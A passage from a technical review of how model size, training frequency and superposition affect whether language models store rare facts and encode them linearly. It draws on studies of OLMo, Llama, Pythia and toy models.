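The 8B Llama model scores higher than the 1B one in every category, and the average rises from 0.45 to 0.50. The gain is largest for buildings, whose heights and floor counts are probably rarer in text than people's genders or countries of birth. We would expect this if the threshold falls with size. However, the maps had to predict the true answer even when the model had not learned it, so the 8B model may have scored higher only because it had learned more facts.

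Ravfogel and colleagues ran a second test that partly separates these explanations. They used T-REx, a dataset that matches Wikipedia text with facts, and kept only facts for which the correct token was among a model's top three predictions. The difference between sizes disappeared, with scores of 0.55 for Llama-3.2-1B, 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.53 for Qwen3-14B. The researchers warn that these scores are not directly comparable because each model had its own set of known facts. Hernandez and colleagues' results have the same problem. If the larger models' sets contained rarer facts, similar scores would be consistent with either a falling threshold or no effect of size on linearity.

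The smallest model in the table, Qwen2.5-0.5B, does slightly better than Llama-3.1-8B on companies, buildings and programming languages, despite having about a sixteenth of the parameters. The difference may come partly from how the models split numbers into tokens. Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so the first token of almost every modern year is "1" or "2", whereas Llama 3 models put up to three digits in one token. All three categories include years, and a map can predict "1" much more easily than "193". As with GPT-J and OLMo-7B, differences between families can be larger than the effect of size.

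Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, found that model size had almost no effect on probe accuracy in the Llama family. They trained linear probes to identify which of five relations, such as child or spouse, linked two names in a sentence. The probes used the contributions of individual attention heads, which move information between tokens, just before the model produced the second name. With five training examples per relation, accuracy was 90.3% for the 1B model and 91.1% for both the 3B and 8B models.

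This test was too easy to reveal much about rare facts. It used only 16 types of relation, and the probes had to identify the relation but not the answer. A model may encode that a sentence is about someone's mother without linearly encoding who the mother is. When the probes used the combined output of all the attention heads instead, accuracy rose from 83.7% for the 1B model to 86.6% for the 3B model, but only to 86.8% for the 8B model.

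The Llama models are also a flawed test of size because Meta made the 1B and 3B models by removing parts of the 8B model and then training them further, partly to imitate larger models. The smaller models may have inherited linear representations that they would not have formed if trained from scratch, which would make the effect of size look smaller than it is.

### Size, exposure and the choice of method

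Valer, Gresele and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with Google's Gemma-2-2B in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026). Their results show how easily the effect of exposure to a concept in training can be mistaken for an effect of model size. They asked each model about properties of whole sentences, such as language and tense, then trained a linear probe to predict the model's answer from its activations on the sentence without the question. At the middle layers, the probe's agreement with the model on the sentence's language was 0.98 for Llama and 0.62 for Gemma, where 1 is perfect agreement. For tense and truthfulness, agreement was at least 0.9 in both models.

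Llama is four times as large as Gemma, but it also saw more text in languages other than English. Gemma trained mostly on English and was much worse at naming the language, scoring 0.59 against Llama's 0.97. So if we exclude gaps distorted by one model giving nearly the same answer every time, the largest gap in linearity is for the property where the two models' exposure differed most. Without training counts, we can't tell how much of that gap comes from size.

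Valer and colleagues also compared their probe with an adapted version of the linear relational embeddings that Merullo and colleagues used. The embeddings worked about as well as the probe for truthfulness, but failed for language, tense and subjectivity. This may be partly because the two methods needed different prompts. The embeddings were also sensitive to settings such as β. A low score for an embedding therefore does not mean that the information has no linear encoding.

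An average of eight Jacobians gives a good map only if the model responds in a similar way to all the subjects. If OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B encoded a relation equally well in the subject's vector, but the later layers of OLMo-7B responded more consistently across subjects, OLMo-7B would have a higher causality score and a lower threshold, even though a linear probe might do equally well on both models. A threshold based on trained probes could therefore scale with model size by a different exponent, or not scale with it at all.

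Larger models have been studied less. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* includes Mistral models with 24 billion and 123 billion parameters, but for these it reports only the correlation between a relation's linearity and how often the model invents an answer. That correlation was 0.90 in the smaller model and 0.58 in the larger one, which doesn't show which model's representations are more linear. The researchers also note that they could not observe how often each relation appeared in training.

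Only one of these comparisons combines different sizes from the same family with training counts.

| Study | Models compared | Several sizes in one family | Training counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues | OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B, GPT-J | Yes, two | Yes |
| Hernandez and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, LLaMA-13B | No | No |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | Two Llama 3 models, two Qwen models, Phi-4 | Yes, two | No |
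| Popovič and Färber | Three Llama 3 models, Qwen3-4B | Yes, three | No |
| Valer and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B | No | No |

### The comparison that is missing

No one seems to have published measurements of the threshold across the sizes of Pythia, OLMo 2 or OLMo 3, although all three families have public training data. Pythia would give the cleanest test because its models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, share their training data. The same counts would apply to all of them, so any difference in the threshold could not come from the corpus or the counting method.

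The smallest Pythia models may recall too few facts to be useful, but those from 410 million to 12 billion parameters still span a 29-fold range in size. Over that range, the threshold should fall about fourfold if b is 0.4 and about fourteenfold if b is 0.8. Either would be easier to distinguish from noise than the 2.2-fold difference between the OLMo models. The several models in between would also let researchers check whether the threshold falls steadily, as it would under a power law. Fitting each map many times with different examples would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

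OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 could extend the test to 32 billion parameters. Their models of different sizes did not all train on the same amount of text, so each model would need its own co-occurrence counts. Rohweder and colleagues have already counted co-occurrences for OLMo 3 7B, so OLMo 3 32B is the obvious model to measure next.

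## Limited capacity and the predicted fall of the threshold

No one has measured the threshold across a whole family of models, so the main reason to expect it to fall with size is theoretical. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a model can store only so much. Training to minimise prediction error therefore fills the model with whatever reduces the error most, and a rare fact gets stored only when nothing else makes better use of the space. Gu and colleagues derive a threshold exponent slightly above 1, higher than the 0.4 to 0.8 implied by the three models that Merullo and colleagues tested. But Gu and colleagues' threshold is a share of the training text rather than a count, and it concerns whether a model can recall a fact, not whether it encodes the fact linearly.

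### What a unit of capacity is worth

Training minimises the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If a model assigns equal probability to 256 possible employers for some person, its loss is 8 bits each time the text names the right one. Storing the answer takes 8 bits of capacity and removes that loss. If this person's employer comes up once in every 10 million tokens, each bit of capacity lowers the average loss by one ten-millionth of a bit per token, which equals the fact's frequency. The length of the answer does not affect this result, because a birth date that takes 15 bits to store also reduces the loss by 15 bits whenever it appears.

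Ordinary text competes for the same capacity. Larger models predict it better, but with diminishing returns, and the loss roughly follows a power law:

L(M) = C + A·M^(−α)

Here M is the model's capacity, which is roughly proportional to its number of parameters. C is the loss that no amount of capacity can remove, A is a constant, and α is the loss exponent. One more unit of capacity lowers the loss by the slope of this curve:

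−L′(M) = αA·M^(−(α+1))

A fact is worth storing if its frequency share is greater than this slope. The threshold share is therefore

f* = αA·M^(−(α+1))

and the threshold exponent b equals α + 1. (This ignores a factor for the share of ordinary text in the training data, which is close to 1 when facts make up a small part of it.)

The exponent includes an extra 1 because the threshold depends on the slope of the loss curve rather than its height. If α is 0.3, a tenfold increase in capacity halves the part of the loss that capacity can remove. One more unit is also a tenth as large a fraction of the total capacity, so adding it lowers the loss by only a twentieth as much as before the increase. The exponent is above 1 however slowly the loss falls.

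The same reasoning predicts a sudden transition. Facts with equal shares all have the same value per bit, whereas the value of extra capacity for ordinary text keeps falling as the model grows. Suppose the two values become equal at a capacity of 100 million bits, and the facts contain 15 million bits in total. The best possible model with 100 million bits stores none of the facts, and the best one with 115 million bits stores all of them. If the training data contained only these facts, no ordinary text would compete for capacity, and the number of facts stored would grow steadily with model size.

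Gu and colleagues prove this for an ideal learner that reaches the lowest loss its capacity allows, and for facts that share no information with the rest of the text. Real models stop training before they reach that loss, and real facts overlap with other text. For example, a passage about Moroccan food may reduce the capacity a model needs to store facts about Rabat.

### Other arguments for a falling threshold

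The quantization model, an older theory of loss curves, leads to the same exponent. As Dai and Zheng describe it in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026), the theory treats knowledge as a list of separate skills, where the k-th most common has a share proportional to k^(−a). A model with room for N skills learns the N most common ones. The total share of the skills it leaves out is proportional to N^(−(a−1)), so the loss exponent α is a − 1. The rarest skill it learns has a share proportional to N^(−a), which is N^(−(α+1)).

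If the skills in the quantization model were concepts with the rank exponent of 1.23 that Smith and colleagues estimated, the threshold exponent would also be 1.23. However, the model assumes that every skill takes up the same amount of capacity, which is unlikely for concepts as different as a birth date and a scientific theory.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, reach a similar conclusion from a simple network that learns several tasks at once. Each task needs a number of features, but the network can hold only as many features as its width. Huang and colleagues prove that the best network keeps the features with the highest utility. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by the feature's strength.

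For example, suppose a common task makes up 97% of the data and a rare one 3%, and the features of both tasks have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first six features have utilities of 0.97, 0.243, 0.108, 0.061, 0.039 and 0.027. The rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.03, which puts it sixth overall. A network of width 5 therefore learns nothing about the rare task, even with unlimited data, while one of width 6 learns its first feature.

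This supports the direction of Gu and colleagues' prediction but not its size. The exponent in this network depends on how quickly the features' strengths fall, which Huang and colleagues chose. It also applies to width rather than the number of parameters.

Sudden thresholds can be compatible with the smooth loss curves of real models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed the loss on individual tokens across more than 100 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stayed level, dropped quickly, and then levelled off again, both as the amount of text grew and as the models grew. The overall loss curve was smooth because the loss on different tokens dropped at different points.

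### Experiments with invented biographies

To test the theory, Gu and colleagues needed facts whose frequency they could control, so they created biographies of invented people. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Every time a biography appeared in training, its five sentences came in a new order and with newly chosen wording. They mixed the biographies with educational web text and trained models with the Pythia architecture, mostly from scratch. They then gave each model prompts such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" and counted only exact answers as correct.

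The first experiments used 320,000 biographies and models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained on 32 billion tokens. For each mixture, accuracy was close to zero in the smaller models and rose quickly above 60% once the model passed a certain size. That size was larger when biographies made up less of the training text.

The same happened when the researchers kept the model fixed and changed the mixture. These are the results for the 70-million-parameter model, averaged over three random seeds. Guessing would score 0.44%.

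| Biographies' share of the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

The model had enough capacity to store all the biographies, even though it failed when they made up a small share of its training text. The five attributes contain about 46 bits per person, or 15 million bits for all 320,000 people. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the limit under ideal training as about 2 bits per parameter, with some estimates as high as 3.6, so this model had room for at least 140 million bits. It also reached 87% accuracy on the same biographies when they made up 80% of the text. At small shares, other text apparently used up that capacity.

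Gu and colleagues found similar transitions in models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but trained them on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens. The theory describes models trained long enough to reach their best possible loss, so these runs are weak evidence that it holds at larger sizes.

The transition occurs with procedures as well as facts. Models trained on worked examples of finding the slope of a line between two points also improved suddenly as the examples became more common. One model that had seen less than 5% of the possible problems solved 60% of new ones, so it had learned a procedure and not just memorized answers.

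### Measuring the exponent

Measuring how the threshold changes with model size requires facts that appear at many different frequencies. Gu and colleagues therefore divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups, ranging from common to rare. Together, the biographies made up 1% of the training text. They defined a model's threshold as the frequency of the most common group on which its accuracy fell below 80%.

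The threshold fell as a power law in model size, with an exponent of 1.152. The researchers separately estimated a loss exponent of 0.283 from the same web text, which predicts a threshold exponent of 1.283.

With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large has a threshold share about 14 times lower (10^1.152 ≈ 14.2). If a model with 1 billion parameters needs a fact to appear once in every 100 million tokens, one with 10 billion parameters needs it only once in every 1.4 billion. The predicted exponent gives a 19-fold fall. If the frequency of concepts falls with rank by an exponent of 1.23, the 14-fold fall lets about 8.6 times as many concepts reach the threshold.

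Any power-law loss curve gives an exponent above 1, so the theory's specific prediction is how far above 1 the exponent is. The theory predicts 0.28 (an exponent of 1.283), and the measured value is 0.15 (an exponent of 1.152). The experiment supports a threshold that falls slightly faster than size grows, but it doesn't confirm the exact link to the loss curve. The researchers also couldn't repeat every experiment with different random seeds because of the cost of training.

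They next looked for the pattern in models that other developers had trained on natural text, using PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about people, places and works. They could not count how often each fact appeared in training, so they used the monthly page views of the matching Wikipedia article as a proxy. A model's threshold was roughly the lowest number of page views above which it answered at least 60% of the questions correctly.

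Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the threshold generally fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes, but the slope differed between families. Page views only roughly approximate frequency, and they don't measure how much text a model saw. If the larger models in a family also trained on more text, some of the fall could come from the extra text.

A wider comparison of 30 models, including Llama 3 models and versions trained to follow instructions, showed a similar trend, and models from the OLMo family fitted it well. Gu and colleagues also used the trend to estimate the sizes of models whose developers had not disclosed them. They estimated that GPT-4 has 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. Popularity thresholds therefore reflect size only loosely across models from different developers.

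### Whether the count or the share matters

In OLMo-7B's checkpoints, the threshold stayed at about 2,000 co-occurrences throughout training, which suggests that the number of co-occurrences matters rather than their share of the training data. Gu and colleagues' results for their 70-million-parameter model suggest the opposite.

| Biographies' share of the text | Training tokens | Appearances of each biography | Accuracy |
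|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 billion | about 400 | 87% |
| 40% | 32 billion | about 400 | 40% |
| 20% | 64 billion | about 400 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 512 billion | about 3,000 | near zero |

Accuracy fell from 87% to about chance as the same 400 appearances became a smaller share of the text, and even 3,000 appearances didn't help. The count therefore can't be all that matters, because then the first three runs would have had similar accuracy and the last would have had the highest. The researchers found the same pattern when they varied the number of sequences the model processed at each training step, so accuracy depends on how often a biography appears per token, not per step.

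As the biographies' share of the text fell, the number of appearances needed also rose well before learning became impractical. For shares of 30% and above, Gu and colleagues fitted the training time needed for 40% accuracy as an exponential function of 1/r, where r is that share. By that fit, each biography needs about 3 times as many appearances at a share of 40% as at 80%, and about 9 times as many at 30%. A lower share also means longer gaps between appearances, during which a small model can lose what it has learned.

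These results can both be right if a model learns a fact only when the fact's share of the training text is at least f*, the threshold set by the model's capacity, and the fact appears at least n times. With D training tokens, the lowest share that meets both requirements is the larger of f* and n/D. The threshold f* falls as models grow, and n/D falls as the amount of training text grows.

Dai and Zheng's theory combines the two effects in a similar way. Capacity determines which skills a model learns, and the remaining loss on each skill depends on how many times the model has seen it. Their formula predicted how loss changes with the training mixture better than earlier formulas, with far fewer adjustable parameters. But they tested it on the loss for whole domains, so it doesn't give the two requirements for a single fact.

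We can estimate which requirement was stricter for OLMo-7B. In the 70-million-parameter model, a biography share of 40% meant each biography appeared once in about 80 million tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model is 100 times as large, so with an exponent of 1.152 its threshold is about 200 times lower, or once in 16 billion tokens. The table compares this threshold with the share needed for 2,000 appearances.

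| Parameters | Training tokens | Share needed for capacity | Share needed for 2,000 appearances | Stricter requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 512 billion | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 256 million | Capacity |
| 7 billion | 41 billion | 1 in 16 billion | 1 in 20 million | Count |
| 7 billion | 2 trillion | 1 in 16 billion | 1 in 1 billion | Count |
| 7 billion | 36 trillion | 1 in 16 billion | 1 in 18 billion | Capacity, narrowly |

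For OLMo-7B, the count was the stricter requirement at every checkpoint, by a factor of 16 even at the last one. A fact that appeared 2,000 times was common enough for the model's capacity, so we would expect the threshold to stay at a fixed count throughout training, as Merullo and colleagues found. For the small model with biographies at 20% of the text, capacity was the stricter requirement, and more appearances made little difference.

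This estimate is rough because it extends a trend from small models to models 100 times larger, applies results for invented biographies to natural text, and uses the same count of 2,000 for both sizes. But the gap of 16 leaves some room for error.

If capacity had set the threshold in both OLMo models, the sevenfold difference in size should have lowered it about 9-fold, from 4,447 co-occurrences to about 470. Merullo and colleagues measured 1,998, a 2.2-fold fall. This is a problem for the capacity theory only if capacity was the stricter requirement, and it probably wasn't. The fall may instead reflect larger models needing fewer examples to learn from, which the capacity argument doesn't cover.

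A direct test would add unrelated text while keeping the number of times each fact appears constant. The first three rows of the biography results report such a test for recall in a small model. Fitting linear relational embeddings to the same models would show whether linear encodings disappear at the same point as recall.

Neither requirement gives a sharp boundary in natural text. Gottesman and colleagues compared what their models could answer at checkpoints 20,000 training steps apart. The models newly learned about 8% of the facts that appeared 1 to 10 times between checkpoints and forgot about 5% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times. Facts differ in how hard they are to learn and how much the surrounding text helps, so a threshold can describe the average over many facts but be wrong for any particular one.

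### What more training text changes

More text raises a concept's count even when its share stays the same, as the comparison of Pythia and Olmo 3 showed. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, according to *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026). That is 18 times the 2 trillion tokens OLMo-7B had been trained on by its last checkpoint.

If the threshold stays at a count of 2,000, the minimum share falls from one in 1 billion to one in 18 billion. With a rank exponent of 1.23, about 10 times as many concepts would meet the threshold. But a dataset in 119 languages has a different mix of topics, so some concepts would gain much more than others.

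Extra text helps a model learn rarer concepts only while the number of times they appear is the limit. Once capacity is the limit, the model doesn't learn them however often they appear. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) reports training models with 44 million and 69 million parameters on company facts alone. When there were more facts than a model could hold, it never memorised as many as 95% of them, even after 3,000 passes through the data.

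Developers often increase parameters and text together, and the exponent then depends on whether researchers measure the threshold as a count or a share. Suppose parameters and text both grow tenfold and capacity is the stricter requirement. The threshold share falls 14-fold, but the threshold count falls only 1.4-fold because there is ten times as much text. The exponent is 1.15 for the share and 0.15 for the count. Researchers who counted appearances could conclude that size has almost no effect, while those who measured shares would find a large effect in the same models.

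If the count is the stricter requirement and stays fixed, tenfold growth in text lowers the minimum share tenfold. Both accounts therefore predict that rarer concepts will pass the threshold when parameters and text grow by similar amounts, but their predictions differ when only one grows.

Developers can also raise a concept's share without a larger model or more text. Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture in which 1.28 million biographies made up 20% of the text, and its accuracy was no better than chance. When they kept 720,000 of the biographies, chosen at random, and repeated them more often to fill the same 20%, accuracy rose to 40%. With 800,000 biographies, each appearing 10% less often than in the 720,000 set, accuracy was only 1.2%.

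Results were similar with real Wikipedia biographies. Adding short lists of names, birth dates and occupations roughly tripled the frequency of each fact without increasing the biographies' share of the text, and a 410-million-parameter model learned 20 times as many facts. In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye (2026) used the training loss to choose which facts to remove from the training data. The resulting model recalled as many facts as a model ten times its size trained on the full dataset. Changing the training data can therefore affect recall of rare facts as much as a tenfold change in model size.

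### Storing a fact and encoding it linearly

Gu and colleagues tested only whether models gave the right answers. Their theory addresses how much information a model can store, not how the model represents it. A model could recall a person's birth date through a direction in its activations or through a nonlinear process specific to that person, and the loss would be the same.

Recall and linearity often go together, but not always. In OLMo-7B, Merullo and colleagues found that accuracy and causality differed by 11 percentage points on average across relations at the end of training. For the relation between a star and its constellation, however, accuracy was 84% but causality was only 44%. These stars and constellations appeared together 21 times on average. The model had learned many of these rare facts without encoding them in a way that one affine map captured.

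If larger models store rarer facts but still need about 2,000 co-occurrences to encode a relation linearly, they will have more knowledge that probes and linear maps fail to find. The capacity argument gives a minimum for the linear-encoding threshold, since a model can't linearly encode information it has not stored. It doesn't show that this threshold falls at the same rate as the threshold for storage, or that it falls at all.

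Huang and colleagues offer more direct evidence, because they also examined activations. They trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on Dolma and inserted examples of artificial tasks at controlled frequencies. In one task, 100 randomly chosen tokens had a hidden order, and each example compared two of them. Models that learned the task encoded a token's place in the order along a single direction in the first layer. Huang and colleagues could therefore use linear regression to measure how well each model represented the order.

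Among models with 1 billion parameters, those that saw the task more often learned this direction faster. When the researchers kept the frequency fixed, larger models learned it faster, and exposure can't explain that difference because every model saw the same share of examples. This is the clearest experimental support for the idea that larger models form linear representations of rarer concepts. However, Huang and colleagues did not estimate a threshold exponent, and an order over 100 tokens is much simpler than most of the concepts that people want to probe for.

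## Interference between features and how larger models reduce it

Features in superposition interfere with one another when a probe or a later layer reads them. They can also interfere during training, when an update that improves one feature damages another. Both kinds of interference should be weaker in wider layers. This may be why the larger models in Huang and colleagues' experiment learned a rare feature faster than smaller models given the same exposure to it.

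### Absent features and noisy features

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studies what happens to rare features when a layer has too few dimensions. It uses a toy model that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a small network trained to compress a long list of feature values into a shorter vector and then rebuild the list. Most features are zero on any one input, and some are active far more often than others.

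Whether the rarer features had directions depended on weight decay, a training setting that shrinks a network's weights. With ordinary weight decay, only the most frequent features had directions, and the vectors for the rest had a length near zero. Liu and colleagues call this weak superposition. When they changed the setting to push every vector towards a length of 1, all the features had directions, but the directions overlapped, which they call strong superposition.

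A concept below the frequency threshold could be absent, as under weak superposition, or present but hard to distinguish from interference, as under strong superposition. A better probe might still find the concept in the second case, but no probe can find it in the first. A linear relational embedding could have a low causality score in either case.

The overlap between two features is the dot product of their directions, each scaled to length 1. If n directions share m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

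√((n − m) / (m(n − 1))),

which approaches 1/√m when n is much larger than m. Squared overlaps are therefore about 1/m. For a width of 2,048, that means a typical overlap of about 0.022, and for 4,096 about 0.016.

One overlap of this size has little effect, but a passage of text activates many features at once. Suppose 100 other features are active, each with strength 1, and a probe reads a concept along the concept's own direction. If overlaps are as often negative as positive, the interference averages zero and has a standard deviation of √(100/m). The table shows how many of the probe's detections would be correct, assuming that the concept has strength 1 when present, the detection threshold is 0.5, and the interference is normally distributed.

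| Width | Standard deviation of interference | Correct alarms, concept in 1 of 10 tokens | Correct alarms, concept in 1 of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.22 | 90% | 0.8% |
| 4,096 | 0.16 | 99% | 13% |

Doubling a model's width reduces interference by a factor of only 1.4, but it reduces false alarms 17-fold because extreme values of the interference cause them. Interference that hardly affects a common concept can make a rare one nearly impossible to detect.

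Rare features tend to overlap more with other features. In a space of m dimensions, the overlaps can all be equally small only if there are at most m(m + 1)/2 directions. In the trained toy models, the roughly m²/2 most frequent features had long vectors with overlaps close to the minimum, while the rarer ones had shorter vectors that overlapped more.

If language models followed this pattern, a layer of width 2,048 would have room for about 2.1 million features with small overlaps, and one of width 4,096 for about 8.4 million. With the rank exponent of 1.23 that Smith and colleagues estimated for concepts, the rarest of these features would be about 5.5 times rarer in the wider layer. Combined with the earlier relation between parameters and width, this gives a threshold exponent of about 0.98, not far below the 1.15 that Gu and colleagues measured for recall. However, this estimate extrapolates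 from toy models with about 10,000 features to language models that may have millions.

Liu and colleagues looked for the same geometry in four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and used its vector in the model's output layer. The mean squared overlap between these vectors was roughly 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell in proportion to 1/m^0.91, close to the 1/m that their theory predicts under strong superposition.

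This is weak evidence about rare concepts. Random vectors also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so the overlaps alone don't show that training arranged the vectors well. Shi and colleagues add that the match supports one interpretation of the output layer but doesn't establish why the loss falls. The vocabularies are also smaller than m²/2, so even the rarest token could have small overlaps. Concepts probably far outnumber tokens, so the same may not be true of them.

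### How width decides which features have a direction

Liu and colleagues switched between weak and strong superposition by changing a training setting. A follow-up, *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026), found that width can produce a similar change. In narrow versions of the toy model, some features had vectors of substantial length and others had vectors of almost zero length, even when all the features were equally frequent. More features had directions as the width grew, until all of them did at a critical width.

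The critical width comes from comparing two costs. Leaving a feature out causes an error whenever the feature is active, and this error doesn't depend on width. Including the feature causes interference, which falls as the layer widens. The costs are similar when the width is roughly proportional to

E × log(n/E),

where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. The number active at once matters much more than the total. With 100 active features, going from a million features to a billion raises the critical width by only 75%, while doubling the number of active features nearly doubles it.

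When some features were more frequent than others, the most frequent ones got directions first and the rarest last. Frequent features also took up more of the available dimensions and had less interference. So as a layer widens, a rare feature should go from having no direction to having a noisy one, and the noise should then fall. However, Guo and colleagues tested only moderate differences in frequency. Several of their results use a rank exponent of 0.2, far below the estimate of 1.23 for concepts.

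Some evidence suggests that language models also lose rare features when they are too narrow. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reports that when narrow models were trained to imitate Pythia-410M, their loss stopped falling at a level that depended mainly on their width. Linear probes showed that coarse concepts survived in the narrow models, and the researchers attribute the remaining loss to many missing fine-grained features. Fine-grained features are probably rarer on average, but this experiment did not measure their frequency.

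In a different toy experiment, superposition seemed to remove the disadvantage of being rare. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, trained a network to reproduce 1,024 features with very different frequencies. When the network had a dimension for each feature, it learned the most frequent ones first, and partway through training it had learned only about 400. When a narrower layer forced the features to overlap, the network learned all 1,024 in parallel.

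Chen and colleagues gave every feature a fixed random direction of the same length. The network could not leave out a rare feature, so the experiment doesn't address whether training creates a direction for it. The narrower network had a higher final loss because it could never fully remove the interference.

### Represented but not readable

A feature may have its own direction and still be impossible to read with a linear probe. Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation (the feature has a direction) from linear accessibility (a linear probe can read it). They worked out how wide a layer must be for each when at most k of n features are active at once.

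Compressed sensing results show that a width proportional to k log(n/k) is enough if any decoding method is allowed, because the decoder can search for the smallest set of active features that would produce the observed activations. A linear probe can't search this way because it takes the same weighted sum for every input. Garg and colleagues prove that linear probes need a width of at least about (k²/log k) × log(n/k), and that a width proportional to k² log n is enough.

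The square comes from the worst case, in which all the interference shifts a reading in the same direction. To keep the total error below ε with k active features, each overlap must be below about ε/k. Typical overlaps are about 1/√m, so m must be at least about k²/ε². The table compares the two sufficient widths for a million features, without the constants, which depend on the allowed error.

| Features active at once | k log(n/k), any decoder | k² log n, linear probes |
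|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 1,400 |
| 50 | 500 | 35,000 |
| 100 | 920 | 140,000 |

The absolute numbers mean little without the constants, but the gap between the columns grows quickly. Garg and colleagues also show that adding an offset and a nonlinear activation function to a probe doesn't help much.

Shi and colleagues point out that these bounds apply to a single set of probes that must work on every possible combination of active features, and that average accuracy on real text can be much better. Ordinary probes can therefore still work. In the earlier example with 100 active features, the interference mostly cancelled out because positive and negative overlaps were equally common. The bounds describe how badly a probe can do on an unusual input, which may matter for safety monitoring, where unusual inputs are often the important ones.

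Doubling a layer's width roughly squares the number of features that linear probes can read, for example from a million to a trillion, if the number active at once stays the same. If the total number of features stays the same instead, doubling the width lets about 1.4 times as many be active at once. Width therefore limits the number of concepts that can appear together more than the total number of concepts.

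None of these bounds depends on how often a feature occurs. They show that directions can be arranged so that features interfere little, and a rare feature could have as little interference as a common one. If rare features are harder to read in practice, the reason must be how training uses the available space.

These results also concern width rather than the number of parameters. *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (Katta, 2024) compares two hypothetical models with the same number of parameters, one twice as wide as the other but with a quarter as many layers. Earlier scaling research suggests that they would perform about equally well. If they also learned the same features and spread them evenly across layers, each layer of the wider model would have to hold four times as many features in only twice as many dimensions, so its features would be more crowded.

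A larger model may therefore have about as much interference as a smaller one if its developers mostly added layers. Liu and colleagues note that developers seem to have done this when going from about 70 billion to 700 billion parameters.

### Why small models forget rare features

Huang and colleagues' theory explains how training can favour common features. Their simple network keeps the features with the highest utility (frequency times strength), so each rare feature has a critical width, at which its utility matches or exceeds that of the weakest common feature the network would otherwise keep.

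In the earlier example, where the features had strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, a task with 3% of the data had a critical width of 6. The table gives the critical widths for rarer tasks.

| Rare task's share of the data | Critical width |
|---|---|
| 3% | 6 |
| 0.3% | 19 |
| 0.03% | 58 |

A task that is ten times rarer needs about 3.2 times the width. If the strengths fell more slowly, as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, it would need ten times the width.

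The order in which a network learns tasks depends on more than their frequency. Huang and colleagues also ran versions in which some tasks needed more features than others. The network sometimes learned features of a rarer task before weaker features of a more common one. Two concepts with the same training frequency could therefore have different thresholds if one is more complex.

Below the critical width, more training doesn't help. When Huang and colleagues extended training from 100,000 steps to a million, the network still did no better than guessing on the tasks that didn't fit. It learned something each time a rare example appeared, but lost it before the next one.

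A network with a single neuron shows how this happens. The neuron can point towards a common task, towards a rare task whose direction is at right angles to the common one, or somewhere in between. Let θ be the neuron's angle from the common task towards the rare one. With learning rate η, each common example changes θ by about −η sin(2θ), and each rare example changes it by about +η sin(2θ). When θ is small, a common example multiplies θ by about 1 − 2η and a rare one by about 1 + 2η.

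With η = 0.01, one rare example increases θ by 2%. If 50 common examples follow, they multiply θ by 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. If θ starts at 0.1 radians, it falls to 0.037 after one such cycle and 0.014 after two. Adding a second neuron changes the outcome, because each neuron can then specialise in one task.

This interference can also happen in larger networks while common tasks still have features left to learn. Once a network has learned the common tasks well, their remaining errors are small and cause only small updates. Huang and colleagues prove that the size of the common tasks' combined update is at most proportional to the square root of their remaining error. A wider network can reduce that error further, which allows rare features to build up over many separate examples.

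To test this, they removed the rare task from training for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then put all the missing examples into one batch, so the total number of examples stayed the same. In narrow networks, the rare feature appeared after each of these batches and faded before the next. Wide networks kept more of it each time and eventually learned the task.

This network is linear, so it can't represent features in superposition. It resembles the extreme case of weak superposition, in which every feature is either fully present or absent. Real language models aren't limited in this way, so Huang and colleagues repeated their tests in them.

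### The OLMo experiments

The five OLMo models trained on the same Dolma text in the same order. The longest runs used about 50,000 batches, or 210 billion tokens.

| Model | Actual parameters | Width | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | 7 million | 64 | 8 |
| 20M | 29 million | 192 | 16 |
| 300M | 371 million | 1,024 | 16 |
| 1B | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 16 |
| 4B | 4.7 billion | 4,096 | 16 |

Apart from the smallest model, the networks have the same depth, so the comparison mostly isolates width.

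Huang and colleagues inserted artificial tasks because the frequency of a natural task is hard to measure, as the same task can appear in many wordings. Each example was three tokens at the start of a training sequence. In the comparison task, the first two came from the 100 ordered tokens, and the third showed whether the first ranked below the second. An example might read "address analyze pony", where "pony" means "true". Nothing in ordinary text would help a model learn this order.

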